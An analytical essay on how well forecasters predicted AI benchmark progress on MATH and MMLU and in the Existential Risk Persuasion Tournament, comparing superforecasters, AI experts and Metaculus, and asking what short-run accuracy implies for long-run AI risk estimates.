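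Cotra describes progress on MATH as "lumpy", because a single paper made the whole jump. A median is a poor summary of a record that moves like this. The record would have stayed near 7% if no well-funded team had reported a serious attempt by June 2022, but it could have gone far higher if one had. The forecast of 12.7% was between these outcomes and not especially close to either. A better forecast would have put most of its probability just above 7% and a modest amount on much higher scores.

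### The limit on the width of forecasts

Hypermind's forecasters could not easily enter a distribution of that shape. The site limited how wide a distribution could be and, unlike Metaculus, did not let people combine a narrow distribution with a wide one. When Lifland published his forecasts in 2021, he complained that the limits seemed arbitrary and made both his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been.

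A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. According to Cotra, the forecasters considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely. Suppose a forecaster entered a bell curve centred on 12.7%, with 95% of the probability below 20%. Minerva's score is more than eight standard deviations above that centre, so the forecaster's log score is about −38. If the forecaster could instead put 90% of the probability on that curve and spread the remaining 10% evenly from 0% to 100%, the log score would improve to −6.9. Had the record been exactly 12.7%, spreading that 10% would have lowered the log score by only 0.1.

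A score of 50.3% is almost exactly at the 95th percentile of the second forecast, so the result would still have been surprising. Lifland said that he would have given more weight to high scores if the site had let him combine distributions, but he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. He had not used the full width that the site allowed for this question.

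The limit on width is a better explanation for the smaller of the two misses, on MMLU, but only a partial one. In his notes from the time, Lifland asked why the maximum width was so low, and he thought there was a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps the crowd's too. The limit doesn't explain the medians for later years, since a forecaster who expected rapid progress could have moved the whole distribution upwards.

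Another feature of the site may have lowered the medians themselves. In a comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, a participant recalled that Hypermind displayed the current record next to the question, and suspected that this drew poorly informed forecasters towards low numbers. Forecasters who saw 6.9% on the screen may have felt that 12.7% allowed generously for progress. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody ran the contest without the display.

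### Whether better forecasters would have seen it coming

Cotra calls the contest's participants superforecasters, which is probably too generous. Steinhardt described them as professional forecasters recruited through Hypermind, and Lifland noted that anyone seemed to be able to enter. The participant who criticised the display thought Hypermind's forecasters were less informed than those elsewhere. Steinhardt later said they had not seemed especially good at AI questions, or had not tried hard enough. The second explanation is plausible because only a few dollars were at stake on each answer for 2022.

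Lifland's forecasts are one check on this, since he had a much stronger record than a typical entrant and was then first on the all-time leaderboard of INFER, a forecasting platform. He did worse than the crowd on these questions because he expected even slower progress on both MATH and MMLU. He still finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly above the middle. Most of the others had also missed badly on the same two questions, so his errors barely affected his rank.

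Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, it won the 2020 and 2021 seasons on INFER and the platform's predecessor, and in 2021 it beat a team of professional forecasters by a wide margin. Steinhardt chose the group for this record and its interest in AI, paid a high hourly rate, and had it use a tool that allowed distributions of any shape, so none of the usual complaints about the Hypermind contest applies to this forecast.

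Samotsvety forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and Minerva's 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of its distribution, meaning the group saw about a 25% chance of a higher record in 2026. Steinhardt inferred that the same score in 2022 must have been much further into the tail. A record can't fall, so the chance of reaching 50.3% by 2022 can't be greater than the chance of reaching it by 2026, but how much smaller it was is less certain. If the 25% was spread evenly over the five years from mid-2021, the chance of reaching that score in the first year was about 5%. If the group expected progress to speed up, the chance was lower.

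A one-in-twenty surprise is not unusual, whereas the Hypermind crowd had given Minerva's score almost no chance. Samotsvety's forecast therefore supports the view that the result was surprising, but it is much weaker evidence that skilled forecasters had made a mistake. The forecast also may not be fully independent of Lifland's, because he belonged to the group.

There is little evidence that AI researchers would have done better. Steinhardt believed that the typical researcher would have predicted even less progress than he did, but his evidence was informal. His students thought he was more optimistic than most of the field, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Cotra looked for comparable predictions that other researchers had made before the event and found none.

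### What the misses should have changed

Steinhardt argued that progress had been surprising even after allowing for the contest's flaws. Forecasters with good records, good pay and a flexible tool had not expected it. The Hypermind crowd had also been more optimistic than he was, so ignorance of AI could not fully explain the surprise. His argument is convincing about what people believed in 2021, but it doesn't establish whether they had good reasons to believe it.

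Owain Evans, an AI researcher, thought the forecasters should have been less sure. Few people had tried to do well on MATH by 2021, so the low scores were weak evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve. He pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He suggested that even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted he was speaking with hindsight. Lifland agreed that he had paid too little attention to how quickly models tend to do well on new language benchmarks, citing SuperGLUE, on which they passed human performance in about a year and a half. But both examples are of fast progress. A fair comparison would also include benchmarks on which models improved slowly, and neither Evans nor Lifland had compiled such a list.

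Forecasters may also have overestimated how hard MATH was. In a comment on Cotra's article, Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about MATH, said that he had looked through the problems and found that many, perhaps most, needed only routine methods. He suspected that the time limit had lowered the students' scores in the 2021 paper. If he is right, part of the forecasting error came from misjudging the test, and that part is weak evidence about how fast AI would improve at other tasks.

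In the comments on Lifland's retrospective, one reader argued that people should expect human-level AI sooner because the forecasts had all underestimated progress. Lifland replied that a few data points should not change anyone's mind too much. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the community expected more progress than occurred. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to strongly outweigh that evidence.

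The gap between these positions depends partly on how many surprises there were. Suppose an observer thinks forecasters are equally likely to be well calibrated about language models or badly biased towards caution. Results above the 95th percentile of their forecasts should occur 5% of the time in the first case and, say, 30% in the second. One such result gives a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of bias to 86%. Two independent results give a ratio of 36 and raise it to 97%. The 2022 results put the probability somewhere between these figures, which is a good reason to suspect bias about language benchmarks. Drawing conclusions from this about when human-level AI will arrive is a much larger step, and Lifland was right to be careful about it.

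Lifland's own views still changed a good deal. Before the contest, he gave slightly more than a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2036, and a 50% chance by about 2060. By July 2022, he gave about a 20% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. He attributed the change partly to MATH and partly to other people's arguments and his own further thinking. He called his method for making such updates "very brittle". He was going by how surprised he felt, without a clear idea of which abilities AI still lacked or what evidence would show that it was about to gain them.

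## GPT-4 and the 2023 results

Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 set the records that resolved both main questions in the second year of Steinhardt's contest. Between the June 2022 and June 2023 deadlines, the record on MATH rose from 50.3% to 69.6% and the record on MMLU from 67.5% to 86.4%. Most forecasts made after Minerva were much more accurate than those made in 2021.

### How GPT-4 set the two records

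OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* announced the model's MMLU score in March 2023. The previous best was 75.2%, by Google's Flan-PaLM. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method, so outsiders could only guess why it did so much better.

Another OpenAI team set the MATH record two months later. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on correct solutions written one step per line. The model generated 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer was right 69.6% of the time.

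The team mainly wanted to find a better way to choose among the solutions. Human labellers marked about 800,000 individual steps as correct, incorrect or unclear, and the team trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is right. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. For example, three steps rated 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 give 0.29. Picking the highest-scoring solution raised accuracy to 78.2%.

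Steinhardt did not count the 78.2% score, because the labelled problems included 4,500 of the 5,000 in the MATH test set and the rules forbade training on test problems. This was a strict reading of the rules, since Lightman and colleagues had kept the other 500 problems out of training and reported results only on those. If Steinhardt had counted the score, his forecast would have been about five points too low instead of three points too high.

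The record is also less exact than it looks because the team scored only 500 problems. They chose the problems at random, so the standard error is √(0.696 × 0.304 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points. The same system could plausibly have scored between 66% and 74% on the full test.

### Where the results fell in the forecasts

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | MATH median | MMLU median |
|---|---|---|---|
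| Steinhardt | 17 July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 17 July 2022 | 74% | about 83% |
| Hypermind | closed 14 August 2022 | 64.1% in mid-July | 72.5% in mid-July |
| Result | 30 June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus's distributions were similar but slightly more optimistic, which made them a little less accurate on MATH and a little more accurate on MMLU.

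According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, GPT-4's MMLU score was far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters predicted, even though they had an extra month. Steinhardt had publicly written in July that their median looked too low, since just combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla would give 74.2%.

On MATH, however, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done better than he had, even though its median was further from the result, because its distribution was narrower and still included the right answer. If that distribution was a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, it put about 4.4% of its probability on each percentage point near 69.6%, compared with about 2.4% for Steinhardt. The log scores would be −3.1 for Hypermind and −3.7 for Steinhardt. On MMLU, however, an equally narrow Hypermind distribution would have scored −6.4, against −3.3 for Steinhardt.

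The MMLU comparison depended entirely on GPT-4. If the deadline had fallen just before its release, the record would have been 75.2%, less than three points above Hypermind's median and almost seven below Steinhardt's. Hypermind's forecast was still too narrow, because it gave almost no probability to a model as good as GPT-4. Steinhardt's allowed for either outcome, with an 18% chance of a record below 74% and a 25% chance of one above 89%.

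### Steinhardt's ranking

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and then Hypermind. This reversed his impression from the year before, when he had thought experts were even more cautious than other forecasters. He suggested that experts who volunteer forecasts may be better than average, and that people try harder when they have to write down a number than in casual conversation.

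Steinhardt attached the caveat "N=2" to his good result. Even two may overstate the number of independent results, since both records came from GPT-4. Two results near the middle of a forecaster's distributions are also weak evidence of good calibration, because distributions that are much too wide will produce them as well. Steinhardt's 80% interval for MATH ran from 55% to 90%.

The two leaders, Steinhardt and Metaculus, were not independent. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* records that Steinhardt's median for MATH was initially 71%, but he moved it to 73% because Metaculus was at 74%. His original number would have been closer to the result. Even the order of the MATH medians is uncertain. Hypermind's median would have been closer than Steinhardt's if the record had been little more than one point lower, which is only half the standard error from testing 500 problems.

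Steinhardt, who had helped Hendrycks and colleagues create MATH, also resolved his own forecast. He called doing both "a bit sketchy" but expected most cases to be clear. The large gap on MMLU doesn't depend on his judgement, so Hypermind's last place there is fairly secure.

Steinhardt's rankings of the XPT groups are much less reliable. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so there was no outcome to score. Instead, he took Metaculus's August 2023 forecast for 2024 and calculated the probability it gave to a result above each group's 95th percentile. A group whose forecast matched Metaculus's would get 5%.

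| Forecaster | Chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, MATH | Chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | not given |

He defended the stand-in by arguing that Metaculus had an extra year of information and had just done well. The extra information is a good reason to trust the later forecast, but it makes the comparison hard to interpret, because Metaculus users in August 2023 had seen GPT-4 and the XPT's forecasters in 2022 had not. Much of the gap therefore reflects how far GPT-4 had shifted expectations, the same surprise that had already counted against Hypermind. Metaculus's good record also rested largely on the same two questions.

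The method also penalises a group for disagreeing with Metaculus before anyone knows who is right. A forecast with a 25% chance of missing badly will probably not miss badly. Steinhardt accordingly wrote only that the superforecasters had "probably" underpredicted progress. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 of the tournament's questions, across all subjects, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

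### Checking the reasons as well as the number

Because two results provide so little evidence, Steinhardt tried another test. In July 2022, he had spent an hour with his research group listing ways MATH scores might improve and roughly how much each could add. A year later, he compared the list with his best guess at what had produced the gain.

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Steinhardt's estimate in 2023 |
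|---|---|---|
| Better selection than majority voting | 8 points, up to 25 | about 10, but disqualified |
| More mathematical training data | about 5 | −1, because the team used less |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
| More general training data | not considered | 2 |

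A good score doesn't show that a forecast was sound, because its errors may have happened to cancel. Someone who expected the whole gain to come from better prompts could have given the same 73%, but would have had little reason to expect success the next year. Checking the reasons behind a forecast also provides several partial tests from a single outcome. From checking his, Steinhardt learned that he had forgotten that larger models usually get more data, and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. On MMLU, he had correctly expected the gain to come from general improvements in language models and not from work aimed at the test.

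The check is still weaker than the table suggests, partly because a forecaster who lists most of the plausible causes and estimates their sizes afterwards will usually find some agreement. Steinhardt's estimates add up to 18 points because he was trying to explain an 18-point gain, but the rise from 50.3% to 69.6% is 19.3 points. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how large GPT-4 was or what data it was trained on. Steinhardt inferred the largest item, 8 points for better reasoning, from a different experiment, in which similar training had raised accuracy on school arithmetic from 74% to 82%. Lightman and colleagues had intended their training step only to make the solutions easier to split up, not to teach the model anything. Steinhardt also left out the effect of voting over more attempts per problem (1,860, compared with 64 for Minerva), although this may have added little.

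Steinhardt's written reasoning is more convincing on whether there would be a breakthrough at all. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across many tasks, or about 1.7 a year. If such releases arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e<sup>−1.7</sup>, or 18%. He put the chance of a year without a major paper on mathematical reasoning at 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be about 6%, but he thought they would tend to go together and that developers might not test a new model on MATH. He settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

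He used the same 18% for MMLU, where the record would probably have stayed below 74.2% in a year without a new leading model. His notes therefore show that he expected both questions to depend partly on one event, a link he could not express with two separate probability distributions.

### A forecaster who already knew the answer

OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Hypermind's forecasts closed in mid-August and the XPT continued until October, so for part of that time forecasters were estimating the abilities of a model that already existed but was still secret.

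Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee who took part in both contests, wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question, among others, because he learned GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Another commenter replied that prediction markets should encourage insider trading because it makes forecasts more accurate. Sanders strongly disagreed, arguing that employees and outside testers have promised to keep such information secret and that betting on it wrongs the company that trusted them.

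His recusal made the contest a better measure of skill. An insider who entered a bell curve centred on 86.4% with a standard deviation of one point would have earned a log score of −0.9, far better than Steinhardt's −3.3, without any ability to foresee progress. The recusal would have been a loss if the aim had been the most accurate possible forecast. Organisers who want both to measure skill and to get the most accurate forecast could let insiders take part but score them separately.

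Insiders may have an advantage in forecasting a model's results even before it is finished. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI predicted its performance on most of a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were largely accurate, but OpenAI cautioned that some abilities remained hard to predict, and it did not report a similar forecast for MMLU.

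Sanders also asked whether Hypermind's 2023 results included old forecasts that people had never updated. Such forecasts can't explain much of the MATH result, because the median forecast had roughly tripled since 2021. They could have contributed to the miss on MMLU, where the median had risen only from 63.4% to 72.5%.

### Whether a calculator counted

The disputed MATH score of 84.3% appeared in August 2023, too late to affect that year's result. The XPT's AI experts had given a median forecast of 80% for 2024, so the score, if it counted, passed their forecast ten months early. Otherwise, the record was still ten points below the forecast.

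Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, used a version of GPT-4 that can write and run short programs while it works. It scored 69.7% on MATH, compared with the 42.2% they cite for ordinary GPT-4. They then told the model to check each answer with more code, for example by substituting it back into the equation, and to try again if the check failed. Finally, they took a vote among several attempts, giving more weight to answers that had passed the check.

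Part of the gain came from letting the model correct its mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues allowed code only once per problem, accuracy was just 6.9 points higher than with no code. It rose much further when the model could run code repeatedly and use the output to revise its answer. This weakens the objection that running code merely replaces reasoning with brute force.

One of the people who collected the human scores for MATH defended the ban on calculators in the comments. He said the students had worked without calculators, so a model with one was taking a different test. He had no objection to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams behind it allow them. His opponent argued that a language model could in principle contain its own calculator, and that an external one runs on the same kind of hardware. He replied that exams ban devices but still let students do arithmetic in their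 heads.

The ban is sensible for a test of reasoning, but there is reason to doubt the claim that the forecasting questions had always assumed it. In his July 2022 forecast, Steinhardt listed calculators among the things that could raise the MATH record. He gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one, if a company laboratory published at least one paper focused on mathematics. He estimated that calculation errors lowered Minerva's score by around 15 points and were probably easy to fix. So Steinhardt, who would resolve the question, seems to have assumed in his own forecast that calculators were allowed. Forecasters who made the same assumption were predicting a different quantity from those who had read the comment about a ban, so no scoring rule can compare their forecasts fairly.

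## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When Steinhardt ranked the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters in 2023, none of the tournament's benchmark questions had reached its deadline. Three have since resolved, along with a question about the Mathematical Olympiad. On all four, the experts had given what happened a higher probability than the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four results together overwhelmingly favors the experts, but the outcomes are closely related, few AI experts took part, and the two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament as a whole.

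### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-run questions goes with particular views about long-run risks. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022.

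Each team summarised the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones, and the organisers awarded prizes for good arguments. For the many questions too distant to score within a reasonable time, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' forecasts.

Accounts of the tournament differ on the size of the two groups. Bridget Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risks, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams must be right, because she also records that 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began.

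The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited them through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader quotes its finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader puts the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback.

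The participants debated 59 questions. Many asked about several years, and the institute's total of 172 questions probably counts each deadline separately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved. On numerical questions about AI, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile forecasts.

### MATH forecasts before and after Minerva

The typical first-stage forecast dates from July 2022, just after Minerva raised the MATH record to 50.3%. The superforecasters' first forecast for the 2024 record had a 95th percentile of 55%. Anyone who knew the record was already 50.3% would hardly have been 95% sure that it would rise by less than five points in two years. Most of the superforecasters had evidently not heard of Minerva, or had no time left to update their forecasts. GPT-4 passed 55% about a year before the deadline.

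The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt suggested that they may simply have heard about Minerva in time. If so, their advantage came from following the field closely rather than foreseeing its results, and a superforecaster could have caught up by reading one paper.

By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially. One participant described the Hypermind crowd's miss on MATH as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The AI experts' final median forecast for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. The superforecasters' median and 95th percentile were both still lower, but further apart than the experts'. Both groups knew about Minerva by then, so the remaining difference between the groups reflects what they expected to happen next.

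### The probabilities on the four AI questions

The third benchmark, QuALITY, consists of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The institute reported these probabilities for what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH record | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU record | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
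| QuALITY record | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Participants gave percentiles for a score or a date, so the institute must have filled in a curve between those points and calculated these percentages from it. For the benchmarks, each percentage is presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score is close to zero. For the Olympiad, it is the probability assigned to dates up to the medal. The averages in the last row are simple means of the four figures above them.

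The institute's summary doesn't include a formula for combining the forecasts of people in a group, and the choice of formula can change the group's forecast a lot. If nine people give an outcome a 2% chance and a tenth gives it 60%, the median is 2% but the average is 7.8%.

A bell curve fitted to the experts' MATH forecasts, with a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, has 21.4% of its probability above a score of about 87%. But Barnett's Metaculus question about the best MATH score by 2025 resolved at 94.8%, and the curve has only about 5% of its probability above that score. Either the institute scored the forecasts against a lower record from earlier in 2024, or it averaged individual forecasts, some of them far more optimistic than the typical one.

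If the percentages do measure the chance of a result at least this good, the superforecasters were too low on every question but seldom far outside their expected range. A probability above 5% means that the result fell below the 95th percentile of the forecast. The superforecasters' probabilities were above 5% on all three benchmarks but not on the Olympiad. In 2023, Metaculus estimated a 50% chance that the MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and the 7.2% suggests that it fell just short. The experts' probabilities were above 5% on all four questions, and the QuALITY result was close to the middle of their forecast.

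### From 65 to 1 down to about 3 to 1

If the questions are treated as independent, the four ratios multiply to about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, using unrounded values). On that assumption, the experts gave the four results together a probability of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. An observer who began with no preference between the groups would become 98.5% confident in the experts' forecasts.

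If one surprise produced all four results, they count as a single piece of evidence, with a ratio somewhere between 2.2 and 3.7. The geometric mean of the four ratios is 2.8, which would make the same observer 74% confident.

Raising 2.8 to the power of the effective number of questions gives a rough overall ratio for cases between these extremes. For four questions with correlation *r*, the effective number is 4/(1 + 3*r*). The ratio is only approximate because this formula describes averages, not likelihood ratios.

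| Correlation *r* | Effective number | Approximate ratio for the experts | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 | 98.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 74% |

A correlation near zero is implausible because better language models raised the records on all three benchmarks, and versions of GPT-4 had already set the 2023 records on two of them. The Olympiad medal came later and required long proofs instead of short answers, so it probably adds the most independent evidence. A ratio between 3 and 10 seems reasonable, which is moderate evidence in the experts' favor.

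Even the range from 3 to 65 depends on using each group's four percentages in place of a joint forecast, the probability that all four results would occur together. Nobody asked the participants for a joint forecast, and group averages can't replace one.

Suppose nine out of ten superforecasters give each of the four questions a 3% chance, and the tenth, who expects rapid progress, gives each 70%. Their average is 9.7%, which matches the real superforecasters' average. If each of them treats the questions as independent, the nine sceptics give all four results together almost no chance, but the tenth gives them 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%. The group's average for the joint outcome is therefore 2.4%. Suppose also that every expert gives each question 24.6%, the real experts' average, and treats the questions as independent. Their joint probability is 0.246<sup>4</sup>, or 0.37%. The superforecasters'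 joint probability would then be more than six times the experts', even though the experts had the higher average on every question.

The real groups were surely less lopsided than this, but the example shows that the averages alone aren't enough to tell even which group gave the joint outcome a higher probability. Each group's members may also have varied between questions, because participants could skip many of them.

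### The two groups across all 38 questions

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would place them at about the 3rd percentile.

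The overall average can easily hide a difference on AI. An advantage on four questions out of 38 shrinks to about a tenth of its size when averaged over them all. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters in at least one other area, climate technology:

| Question about 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
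| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. AI then beat expectations, while climate technology fell short. The experts in the two fields were different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone was optimistic about technology in general. But specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study. If so, the AI experts succeeded partly because they studied the technology that did well.

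Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. If a forecaster gives a deadly attack a 3% chance, the algorithm gives it none, and no attack comes, the algorithm's Brier score is better by 0.0009. This would happen 97% of the time even if the true probability was 3%. On MATH, however, predicting no change from Minerva's 50.3% would have been very inaccurate.

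Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, far more than the difference in accuracy between the groups. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat the trend. Taking a median largely cancels errors made in different directions, but it can't remove an error that the whole group shares, such as underestimating language models.

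Discussion may make shared errors more likely. Hadshar reports that, during the tournament, the standard deviation of forecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI experts. Thirty superforecasters who reach similar answers after reading each other's arguments provide less evidence than thirty who reach them separately.

The institute's summary only partly accounts for dependence between questions. It averages the four AI probabilities, which avoids the exaggeration that comes from multiplying them, but it presents no adjustment for questions that share a cause. Its confidence intervals for participants' risk estimates come from a bootstrap within groups of participants. They indicate how much the estimates might change with different people, but not how the accuracy rankings might have changed if AI had progressed more slowly.

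Questions on subjects other than AI were also linked. Williams lists separate questions about biological attacks by states and by other groups, with thresholds of at least 1,000 and at least 100,000 deaths. If no attack kills 1,000 people, these questions all resolve to no. An average correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 38 questions to the equivalent of about eight independent ones. The near-tie between superforecasters and experts is also uncertain, because a comparison with so little independent evidence could miss a real difference.

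Earlier research gives little reason to favor either forecasters or domain experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a literature review, found surprisingly few direct comparisons, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. The review also challenges the popular belief that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, since part of that advantage came from a better way of combining the forecasts.

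### Whether AI experts beat the superforecasters

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats a claim from Steinhardt's 2023 article that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year of his experiment, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. His evidence that experts were too cautious in the first year came from informal conversations, and his experts in the second year were the XPT's volunteers. The claim therefore wrongly implies that he followed the same two groups for two years.

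The results since then support his view that the XPT's AI experts would do better than its superforecasters on benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence about AI experts in general, partly because the group was so small. Hadshar records that only five AI experts forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and nine forecast the date of advanced AI. About 30 superforecasters answered each question. If the 21.4% for MATH is an average over nine experts, changing one person's forecast from 10% to 80% would move it by almost eight percentage points, about two-thirds of the gap between the groups.

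These few people were also probably not typical AI researchers. The institute had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk, whose members had often thought about rapid AI progress long before 2022. They may have had good reasons to expect rapid progress, and the results are some evidence that they did. But people who volunteer because they take powerful AI seriously will forecast well whenever progress is fast, even if they can't predict which years those will be.

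The superforecasters also appear to have underestimated spending on AI training. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the experts' median was $65 million. By 2023, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* described the tournament's forecast as inaccurate, and rough estimates put the cost of GPT-4 alone at about $60 million. This result adds little separate evidence, because heavy spending on training is one reason benchmark scores rose so quickly, and a forecaster who underestimated the spending would naturally have underestimated the scores too.

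The claim therefore holds for this tournament and these AI questions, but there is no good basis for extending it to all experts or all kinds of AI questions. A fairer test would include questions on which the experts expected less progress than the superforecasters did.

### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

This comparison matters for more than benchmark scores, because the AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The two groups' track records might settle the disagreement if discussion can't.

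The institute divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and compared the groups' views on long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One reason may be that worried and unworried participants did not disagree much on the short-run questions. Karger and colleagues found that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If both groups expect nearly the same things in the next two years, the events of those years can't show which group is right about 2100.

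Chance may also hide a real relationship. Suppose skill explains a fifth of the variation in people's accuracy scores, luck explains the rest, and the true correlation between skill and views on risk is 0.3. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.13. The dropout rates imply that around 110 people finished the tournament. In a group of that size, luck alone regularly produces correlations of up to 0.19 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.13 would be indistinguishable from zero. Also, most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging the danger of AI.

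The results on the four AI questions give some reason to trust the experts' 3% more, because views about the pace of AI affect views about its risks. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when asked to suppose that AGI or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. But four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, only half of the experts' figure. A superforecaster could therefore admit to having been wrong about the pace of progress and still reasonably disagree about the danger. Much of the dispute is about what very capable AI systems would do and whether people could control them, and MATH scores provide almost no evidence on that.

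Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the superforecasters' side, because participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. But superforecasters outnumbered experts and were more likely to stay until the end, so someone with a low estimate could often do well by assuming that others agreed. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were, but this doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

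The long-run estimates are also fragile. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was about 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of the answers were inconsistent. Members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect. That is plausible, but the main tournament did not test it.

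The next questions resolve in 2030, and the groups disagree more sharply on one of them. The AI experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1; otherwise, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

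## The o3 announcement in the middle of a forecasting survey

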